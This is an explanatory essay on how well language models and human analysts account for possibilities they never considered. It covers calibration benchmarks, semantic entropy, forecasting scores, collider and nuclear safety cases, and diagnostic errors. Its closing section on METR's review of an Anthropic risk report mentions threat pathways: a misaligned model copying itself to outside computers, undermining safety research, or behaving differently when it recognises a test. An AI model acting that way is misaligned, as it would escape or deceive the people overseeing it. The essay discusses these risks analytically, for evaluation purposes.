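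GPT-4o's claim may not be as severely overconfident as it looks, because the 40 expressions yield at most eight different sets of predictions, and nine expressions could include all eight. The claim also concerns only one problem, and "sufficient" does not imply any particular probability. It may mean only that the response gives the user enough examples.

HypoSpace could support a much better test. After a model finished its list of causal graphs, the researcher would ask it how likely the list was to include a graph picked at random from the complete set. The correct probability is the model's recovery, which the researcher already knows. Repeating this over many problems would measure calibration and coverage together. It would also show how the remedies affect confidence. A model that has just written a longer list may become more certain that nothing is missing, whether or not the list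 has improved.

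## Measured calibration on open-ended questions and unfamiliar inputs

HypoSpace did not ask models how complete they thought their lists were, but many studies have asked models how confident they are in a single answer. If a model allows for answers it has not thought of, its confidence should fall when a question is open-ended or unlike anything in its training data.

### Classifiers far from their training data

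The oldest evidence comes from image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A network with classes for cats and dogs but no "other" class must therefore divide all its probability between cats and dogs, even if the picture shows a lorry. The most cautious answer it can give is 50% for each.

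In 2019 Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved that a very common kind of network does the opposite far from its training data. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLUs, units that turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input and multiply it by a growing number α. The input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the gap between two class scores is

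a + bα.

For almost every starting input, b is not zero, so the gap a + bα grows without limit as α increases, and the leading class's probability approaches 100%. If there are two classes, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, that probability is 82% at α = 10, 99.6% at α = 50 and 99.997% at α = 100, even though the input may look like neither class.

Real photographs never get that far away, because brightness has a maximum. In the same year, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested milder changes, such as blurring pictures or adding noise, and compared several methods of estimating uncertainty. Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the changes grew stronger. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's scores to fit labelled examples, worked well on familiar data but lost much of its benefit on altered data. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks,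 generally held up best.

Researchers call two different kinds of input out-of-distribution. If a classifier with a "cat" label sees a blurred photo of a cat, the right label is available but gets too little weight. If the classifier has no "lorry" label and sees a photo of a lorry, the right label is missing. Only the second case needs a catch-all label such as "none of these". A language model is less constrained, since it can write any answer and attach any confidence to it.

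### Confidence responds too little to difficulty

Michael and colleagues found that eleven language models were overconfident by 9 points on average, but calibration differed greatly between question sets. The models were overconfident when spotting false answers and on the law-school logic problems. On science trivia and on reading questions from an American college-entrance exam, all but the smallest were underconfident.

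The LifeEval test varies difficulty while keeping everything else the same. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model estimates the person's age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables provide the actual probability for any estimate.

For guesses that had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the probability 92.0%. Confidence rose with the wider range, but by much less than the probability did. The five reasoning models did much better than the six chat models. Their expected calibration error averaged about 4 points, compared with 15 for the chat models, and the correlation between their confidence and the actual probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48.

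Every possible age at death is obvious, so missing hypotheses cannot explain these errors, and LifeEval measures only misweighting. The result is still discouraging for cases where the model never considers the right answer, because the chat models responded weakly even to a change in difficulty stated in the question.

### Unfamiliar subjects and languages

*MSQA* (2026) tests models on short factual questions about different cultures, in those cultures' languages. Most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 34 points for GPT-5.2, 39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 68 for Qwen3-Next. *MSQA* describes GPT-5.2 as reasonably calibrated, but 34 points is a large gap. The questions are also hard, so these figures do not show how much of the overconfidence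 comes from unfamiliarity.

Translation comes closer to isolating unfamiliarity, because the questions stay the same. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, put 7,494 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five languages and asked it to include a phrase expressing its certainty. It was less accurate in Mandarin than in English (76% against 81%) but used strongly confident wording in more of its answers (80% against 42%). Of those strongly worded answers, 18% were wrong in Mandarin and 11% in English. Mandarin speakers also use strong expressions more often, so the model may have been following the habits of the language.

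*SciPredict* (2026) tested another kind of unfamiliar question by having models and human experts predict the outcomes of natural science experiments whose results the models had never seen. The experts' confidence tracked their accuracy, but the models' confidence was poorly calibrated. The models were more accurate on the experiments that the experts had rated as more predictable. The experts could therefore tell, at least roughly, which questions were answerable, while the models' confidence reflected little of this distinction.

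Some recent models are better calibrated, though two leading models from the same year can evidently differ a lot. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

### The same questions with and without options

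A list of options can supply a right answer that a model would not have thought of, so asking the same questions with and without the list should show how much the model depends on it. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that options raised accuracy most for small models. Larger models were better calibrated overall but still systematically overconfident when they had to write their own answers. Options reduced overconfidence on ambiguous questions but did little where the models already recalled the answer with high confidence.

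*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) shows how answer options help. Models solved the same calculation problems both as multiple-choice questions and by writing code to compute the answer. When the code gave a badly wrong value, the same model often reached that value on the multiple-choice version too, then picked the nearest option. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its value was not on the list. Here the list contained the right answer but not the model's, which is the reverse of deleting the right answer from the options. Without options, the model would have had no warning that its value was wrong. The study measured only accuracy, so it is unknown whether the models' confidence fell when their value was missing from the list.

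A complete list of possible answers does not guarantee calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models four-option questions, and five of them had worse Brier scores than someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% confidence. Two models did about as well as the one human tester.

Calibration is also harder to measure on open-ended questions. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), changing the text around a question shifted an ECE-based measure by an average of 0.24 or 0.28 on open-ended questions, depending on the grading method. On multiple-choice questions the average shift was 0.07, and most of that came from one model. The comparison is rough because the two formats used different prompts, but a single calibration figure is clearly less reliable for open-ended questions than for multiple-choice ones.

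Measuring confidence by agreement among samples introduces another error. If a model chooses at random among ten equally likely answers, the most frequent answer in five samples always has a share of at least 20%, and about 70% of the time its share is 40% or more, although the model gives each answer only 10% of the time. Choosing the most frequent answer and measuring its share on the same samples therefore overstates the model's confidence. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) avoids this by choosing the answer with one set of samples and measuring its frequency with another. On five commercial models, the two methods agreed on easy questions but diverged on hard ones, where using separate samples gave a smaller calibration error. Some of the overconfidence that researchers have measured on hard open questions may therefore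 come from reusing the samples.

### Hard expert questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. About three-quarters require a free-form answer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives each model's accuracy and a calibration error based on its stated confidence. This error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

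The first models tested had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80. By late November 2026, the highest accuracy on the leaderboard was 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39. That is an improvement, but a model with that accuracy would have the same error if it reported 94% confidence on every question. The next two models were both right about 46.5% of the time but had calibration errors of 20 and 51, so calibration can evidently be better even when accuracy is not.

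The way the organisers chose the questions makes models look overconfident. They considered a free-answer question only if several leading models had failed it, and about 13,000 of 70,000 submissions passed this filter. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80% confident on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. If an examiner keeps only the 200 it got wrong, its average confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero. The effect should be weaker for newer models, which were not part of the filter, but they may make some of the same mistakes as the older ones.

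The same filter tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because even a model that knows the right answer will be marked wrong. If 5% of submissions have a wrong key and the models can answer 80% of the rest, wrong keys make up 21% of the questions that remain. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam, judged 668 questions sound as published, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689.

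With the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 40 to 32. On the questions where the problem or the answer had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Many of its confident answers had been marked wrong because of mistakes in the original questions or answer key. The revisers used models' answers as one source of evidence, which could have biased some of the revised keys towards those answers, although experts made the final decisions.

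### Forecasts

Forecasting should be a good test of whether models allow for the unexpected, since nobody knows the answer when the model replies. But most forecasting tests use questions with a complete list of outcomes. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), for example, asked four models 150 questions and had them give a confidence and a "yes" or "no", with "no" covering every outcome the question didn't name. *WorldReasoner* (2026) also includes open questions about quantities and dates, where an unlisted answer is most likely, but it scores confidence, using Brier scores, only on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

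A score for free-form forecasts does exist. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), the forecaster gives one answer and the probability q that it is right. With the Brier score turned round so that higher is better, the forecaster earns

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

If an answer has a true chance r of being right and the forecaster reports probability q, the expected score is 2rq − q², which is highest when q = r. Suppose a forecaster can think of three candidates for a government post and gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. If such lists include the person appointed only 60% of the time, and the forecaster weighs the listed candidates correctly against each other, the favourite's chance is 60% of 50%, or 30%. Reporting 30%, which leaves room for an unlisted candidate, scores 0.09 on average, while reporting 50% scores 0.05.

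Brier scores can mislead when compared across questions with different base rates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that someone who only reports the base rate scores 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. Lower scores are better, so the second looks far superior, although neither takes any skill.

Forecasts of a model's own success are an especially severe test of calibration. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test. In August 2026 the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unproved conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state its chance for each. They excluded 13 that were unclear, already solved or flawed as stated, and the model then worked on the other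 87. It resolved nine (10%), with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, compared with an average forecast of 62%.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The forecasts still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71, though nine successes are too few to measure this precisely. Dividing every forecast by six would have made the average forecast match the actual success rate without changing the ranking.

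Part of the gap may arise because the model chose the conjectures itself. Out of the many open conjectures in the field, the ones it rated most solvable will include a disproportionate number that it overrated. Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model often mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a proof. It gave one conjecture a 90% chance and then got stuck on inequalities it could not prove. When it made the forecast, the model may not have considered such an obstacle at all, or it may have considered it and judged it minor. The forecast is equally overconfident in both cases, so we cannot tell from the score which one occurred.

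### Semantic entropy and consistent errors

When a model answers in its own words, researchers often estimate its uncertainty with semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024. They sample several answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing, typically by checking whether each implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

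H = −Σ p_k × log p_k.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and its answers, grouped by meaning, fall into groups of five, three and two. With natural logarithms, the entropy H is about 1.03. It would be 2.30 if all ten answers meant different things and 0 if they all meant the same thing. Rewording an answer does not change H, which is the method's advantage over measures based on exact words.

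Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and all ten answers amount to "Sydney". The semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten answers were "Canberra". Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, so it can be 0 even when the model never produces the right answer.

Models repeat the same false answer often enough to weaken error detection that relies on disagreement between samples. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) drew ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B on a reading-comprehension test. For about 12% of its false answers, all ten were identical. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test, counting an error as consistent only if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's default answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models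 made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. This method may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. The researchers sampled at a fairly low temperature, which makes repetition more likely.

They also tested how well different methods separate errors from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs for consistent errors across four models and two question sets.

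| Method | AUROC on consistent errors |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 |
| That classifier plus one trained on another model's activity | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors. It fails on consistent ones almost by definition, because the model's answers don't vary when it makes a consistent error but do vary on some questions it gets right. The other rows are more informative, showing that a model's internal activity gives some evidence that a repeated answer is wrong and that a second model adds more. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent one, partly because the larger model gets more answers right.

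Reasoning appears to make errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per problem from two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The main measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If five answers are wrong, three of them "12" and two "15", that chance is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4), or 40%. On a standard set of mathematics problems, reasoning raised the average from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. The average rose on all five test sets for both models, and the pattern persisted on problems that each model got wrong both with and without reasoning.

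Reasoning also reduced the models' errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. However, disagreement among samples predicts the remaining errors less well.

A model's samples can therefore agree strongly and still often be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a graduate-level science question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Each question listed four options, so the right answer was always available, even if the model rarely chose it. Althoubi notes that the data came from separate runs by students, with no record of the exact model version, so the 48% is approximate.

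### Was the right answer among the candidates?

Most of these benchmarks record the model's confidence and whether its answer was right, so they cannot show whether a confidently wrong model never produced the right answer or produced it and preferred another. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) observes that high semantic entropy signals uncertainty without identifying the cause, so that measure does not settle the question either.

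A simple addition would help. Researchers could sample several answers to each question, record whether the right one was among them, and compare confidence between the two groups of questions. If the right answer is absent, the model's choice is always wrong, so

overconfidence = (share present) × (confidence when present − accuracy when present) + (share absent) × (confidence when absent).

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 answers from each of three open reasoning models on each of 150 competition mathematics questions. The most frequent answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7%. It was therefore absent in 12.3% of cases and present but outvoted in 9.3%. When the most frequent answer was wrong, the right answer was present 43% of the time, with a 95% interval of 32% to 56%.

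Better judgement between candidate answers would help most in predicting people's positions, unlike on the mathematics questions, where a better list of candidates would help most. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) had models predict the positions that particular people would take. When Gemini Flash listed several possible positions with probabilities, the right one was on its list in 73.2% of cases, but the model gave it the highest probability in only 34.8% of those. So it chose the right position in about 25% of all cases, listed it but chose another in 48%, and left it off the list in 27%. Nearly two-thirds of its errors came from weighing the candidates badly.

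Neither study compares stated confidence on questions where the right answer was present with stated confidence on questions where it was absent, but Ma and Zhang's figures allow a hypothetical comparison. The vote was right 89.4% of the time when the right answer was present. A model that reported 90% confidence on every question would have been overconfident by 11.6 points overall, and 11.1 of those points would have come from the questions where the right answer was absent.

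That calculation can mislead, however. A model that reported 78.4% confidence on every question would be perfectly calibrated overall, yet 78.4 points overconfident where the right answer was absent and 11 points underconfident where it was present. High confidence where the right answer is absent may therefore reflect poor discrimination between the two kinds of question, even in a model that has allowed for missing answers.

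A better version would ask the model for two figures: u, its probability that none of its candidates is right, and v, its probability that its chosen answer is right if one of them is. Let t be the actual share of questions with no right candidate, and a the accuracy on the rest. For questions with the same stated figures, the model's total overconfidence is

(1 − u) × v − (1 − t) × a = (1 − u) × (v − a) + a × (t − u).

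The first term on the right measures misweighting among the candidates, and the second measures how much the model underestimates the chance that the right answer is missing. If a model in Ma and Zhang's test had stated u = 2% and v = 95%, its overall confidence would have been 93.1%, which is 14.7 points too high. About 5.5 of those points would have come from misweighting and 9.2 from underestimating how often the right answer was missing.

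Drawing more samples moves some questions from "absent" to "present". An answer that appears once in a thousand attempts was available to the model only in a weak sense, so a study should report results for several sample sizes. It should also avoid short lists of options. With four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time, so almost every error would look like misweighting.

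Ma and Zhang also tried to correct wrong votes by asking for eight more attempts and changing the answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model usually confirmed the original vote and rarely changed the answer. When the model instead wrote programs to solve the problem, and at least six of the eight had to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. Some of the corrected answers may already have been among the original 16 attempts, but the difference suggests that trying a different approach uncovers more errors than repeating the same one.

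## High-stakes decisions in situations without precedent

Measuring calibration takes many cases with known outcomes. No such cases exist when people decide whether to switch on a new kind of particle accelerator or deploy an AI system more capable than any before it, and these decisions may allow no second attempt. Analysts can still calculate a probability of disaster, but the calculation omits whatever they did not think of.

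### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

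The report gives only P(X given A), the chance of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is flawed. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the original calculation would hardly change it.

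"Not-A" covers every way the argument could be wrong, not only missing hypotheses. Ord and colleagues ask whether the background theory and the model built from it are adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. An overlooked mechanism is a fault in the theory or the model, while confusing metric and imperial units is a fault in the calculations.

"Probing the Improbable" uses several rough sources to estimate how often arguments fail. One statistical study implied that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York needed about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of disaster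 was below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%.

That collider's safety case did have a serious flaw that experts had missed. It relied on the fact that the Moon and stars have survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can exist only where such disasters have not happened, so our own survival is weaker evidence than it seems. When they corrected for this, the conclusion still held, and they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

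The estimate therefore depends on P(X given not-A), which is as hard to estimate as Barnard's probability of heads given "something else". For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the risk people might accept. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion, P(X) would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument. A physicist could reasonably reply that 0.15% is already very high for a disaster that needs several speculative hypotheses to be true at once, which is the kind of additional argument they were asking for.

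### Does error cut both ways?

A flaw in an argument could mean that the true risk is lower than the report says. Ord and colleagues agree that this is possible, but when a report gives a risk of one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it can be much higher. The same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates and barely changes moderate ones. If a report gives a 10% risk, a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, changes the estimate to 9.99%.

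Another objection is that every new argument might also be flawed, so the doubt never goes away. They reply that independent arguments can make the doubt very small. Suppose two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion if at least one of them is sound. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is also one in a thousand, the total risk is about two in a billion.

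The result of this calculation depends heavily on whether the arguments fail independently. If the second argument has a 10% chance of failing whenever the first does, the total rises to about one in 10 million. Two teams that use the same data, or consult language models with similar tendencies, may have much less protection against error than they would calculate by multiplying the probabilities.

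In a 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If that was wrong, they argued, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside dense bodies long ago and done visible damage. They also calculated that if both arguments failed, the black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

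### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Ord and colleagues, its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to absorb neutrons and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily, and lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The bomb therefore had far more fusion fuel than its designers had allowed for, and the extra neutrons caused more fission in the surrounding uranium.

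The designers were leading physicists who knew the stakes and understood nuclear reactions well. They already had the concepts needed to predict the result, but they left out a mechanism they could have described. With more time, they might well have caught the omission, and so might a second group with a different model.

Ord and colleagues contrast this with Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Kelvin calculated how long a molten planet would take to cool, without allowing for heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because geophysicists have since found that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's model would barely change the answer. Kelvin's larger mistake was to assume that heat moved through the Earth's interior only by conduction. The engineer John Perry pointed this out in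 1895, before the discovery of radioactivity, and showed that if the interior were more mobile, the Earth could be billions of years old.

### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers use the term *completeness uncertainty* for the risk that an analysis leaves out. A probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor lists events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and uses diagrams such as fault trees to estimate how often each would damage the core. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NUREG-1855, distinguishes completeness uncertainty from uncertainty about particular numbers, such as how often a valve fails, and uncertainty about how to model a process.

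An assessment may deliberately leave out some hazards, such as earthquakes or accidents while the reactor is shut down. Analysts can then extend the assessment, or show that the omitted hazard adds little risk even under pessimistic assumptions. They can't do either for a hazard nobody has recognised, so the regulator relies on safety margins, on monitoring how plants perform, and on defence in depth, which means several layers of protection so that one failure does not cause a disaster. The regulator can require these measures without assigning a probability to the catch-all.

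The approach developed partly in response to an overconfident study. In 1975 a team under Norman Rasmussen estimated that American reactors would have about one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. Three years later, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that no fault tree can be mathematically complete, and that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Fire was one hazard that needed more attention. In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation, and the fire disabled many of the safety systems. Later assessments found that at some plants fire contributed about as much to the estimated risk as internal equipment failures did.

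By early 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's rate implies about 0.7 accidents with a melted core over that time, but there had been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the chance of at least three was about 3%. The comparison is unfair to Rasmussen, because the study did not cover Soviet reactors or the Japanese coast. Also, not all the accidents came from hazards that no one had considered. In 2008 the company that ran Fukushima calculated that a tsunami there might reach more than 15 metres, but by 2011 it had not built protection against one. A longer list of hazards would not have helped, because the company already knew about this one.

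### Diagnoses that nobody considered

Medicine offers better evidence than rare disasters because physicians often learn later what disease a patient had. In 2005 Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon analysed 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine. Errors in thinking contributed to 74 of them, and lack of knowledge was rarely the problem. The most common error in thinking was premature closure, in which a physician finds a plausible diagnosis and stops considering alternatives.

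In 2013, Hardeep Singh and colleagues studied 190 missed or delayed diagnoses in American primary care. Many were familiar conditions such as pneumonia, heart failure and urinary infections. In 81% of the cases, the notes from the first visit listed no alternative diagnoses. Physicians don't write down everything they think of, so this figure overstates how often they considered only one disease. Most of them had certainly heard of pneumonia, so these cases are more like forgetting a known possibility than failing to conceive of a new one.

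Failing to consider the right disease explains only some diagnostic errors. In 2009 Gordon Schiff and colleagues collected 583 diagnostic errors that physicians had reported. They traced 44% to testing, such as not ordering a test or not following up on its result. Another 32% were errors of judgement, which included both failing to consider the right diagnosis and giving too much weight to a competing one.

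In a 2013 experiment, Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 physicians two easier and two harder cases based on real patients and asked them to rate their confidence in their diagnoses. The physicians were right 55% of the time on the easier cases and 6% on the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests, so overconfidence could keep them from finding evidence that they were wrong.

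Suggesting alternatives can help if it happens early enough. In a trial that Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues published in 2015, some general practitioners saw a list of possible diagnoses before questioning simulated patients. Their odds of reaching the right diagnosis were about 31% higher than those of physicians without a list. Physicians who saw the suggestions only after forming their own diagnosis did no better than the group without a list, perhaps because they had already gathered evidence with one explanation in mind.

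### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies now have to judge the risk of systems that have no close precedent. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report*, a long assessment of catastrophic risk. It covers several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It concludes that the risk from misalignment was low as of mid-July.

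The report describes eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself to outside computers or undermining safety research. It puts all other pathways in what amounts to a catch-all and argues, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient", that harm through them is also low. The argument relies mainly on Anthropic's careful search for other pathways. This is a no-alternatives argument, and research on misaligned AI is too young for a failed search to provide much evidence.

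METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than any safety gained from alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

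That last doubt matters because a clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the tests are less sensitive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the tests raise a false alarm on 5% of safe models. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the probability of danger to about 1%. If they catch only 30%, it lowers the probability to just under 8%. METR (2026) had already questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment tests in March, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

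Limited capability is a better reason for confidence in one respect, because a model that cannot carry out any catastrophic plan is safe even if it has a form of misalignment nobody has thought of. But the argument stops holding as models improve, and it assumes that evaluators can tell what a model can do. Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities or dangerous tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

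The review was also only partly independent as a second argument. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers could find gaps in the reasoning, but they also lacked any evidence that Anthropic had failed to collect.

METR had more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,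 saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Earlier assessments had similar problems. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that an older set of models posed very little risk from automated research, but did not think the company's report adequately supported it. A commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". It also describes how Anthropic retroactively changed a rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier. The original rating had depended on safeguards that were not all working.

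*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers still have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. If so, an outside auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests properly and still learn little about the risk.

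### What precautions cost

None of the possible precautions requires a complete list of dangers, but each needs some other condition to hold.

| Precaution | Main cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain or defer | Lost benefits, or harm while waiting | The status quo is tolerable, or someone else knows more |
| Keep the decision reversible | Slower or smaller benefits | Harm shows up early and stops when the action does |
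| Add a safety margin | Money, space or performance | The unknown cause acts through a quantity that has a margin |
| Make a second argument | Experts' time | The arguments do not share the same flaw |
| Plan for awareness growth | Resources held in reserve | Past surprises give some idea of how likely new ones are |

Steele and Stefánsson give an example that combines some of these. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, a cactus that has invaded Australia. She can pay people to uproot it, or release a moth that may eat it. She has considered whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it might attack native plants.

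Suppose success is worth 100, failure costs 10, and the moth has a 60% chance of working. Compared with carrying on as before, releasing it is worth 56 on average. Now let t be the probability of some unforeseen disaster that would cost 1,000 overall. Releasing the moth is then worth

56 × (1 − t) − 1,000 × t,

which falls below zero once t exceeds 5.3%. She could instead run a contained trial that costs 10 and has an 80% chance of revealing the disaster in time. The trial is the best choice for any t between about 1% and 18%. At 5%, it is worth about 33, compared with 3 for releasing the moth at once. She therefore doesn't need a precise value for t, or any idea of what the disaster would be. A rough estimate from earlier releases of foreign species might be enough.

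In reality, the moth worked very well in Australia in the 1920s, though some other species that Australians released to control pests became disasters. The same moth was later released in the Caribbean, reached Florida by 1989 and now threatens native North American cacti. A trial in Australia could not have revealed that threat. A small experiment might also fail to reveal the global effects of solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting more sunlight. Steele and Stefánsson use it as an example of a technology with consequences that nobody can yet predict.

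<br>

Safety margins have a similar weakness. Castle Bravo's yield was almost twice the highest prediction, so a plan that allowed for double that prediction would have covered it. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so planning for the blast from double the yield would have meant increasing safe distances by only about 26%. Fallout was harder to plan for because it also depended on the wind. The Japanese boat was outside the danger zone that the Americans had announced.

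Deferring is sensible when waiting does little harm or another person knows more, but it doesn't help if that person would overlook the same possibilities. A physician can send a puzzling patient to a specialist, but deciding to wait is dangerous if the patient is bleeding.

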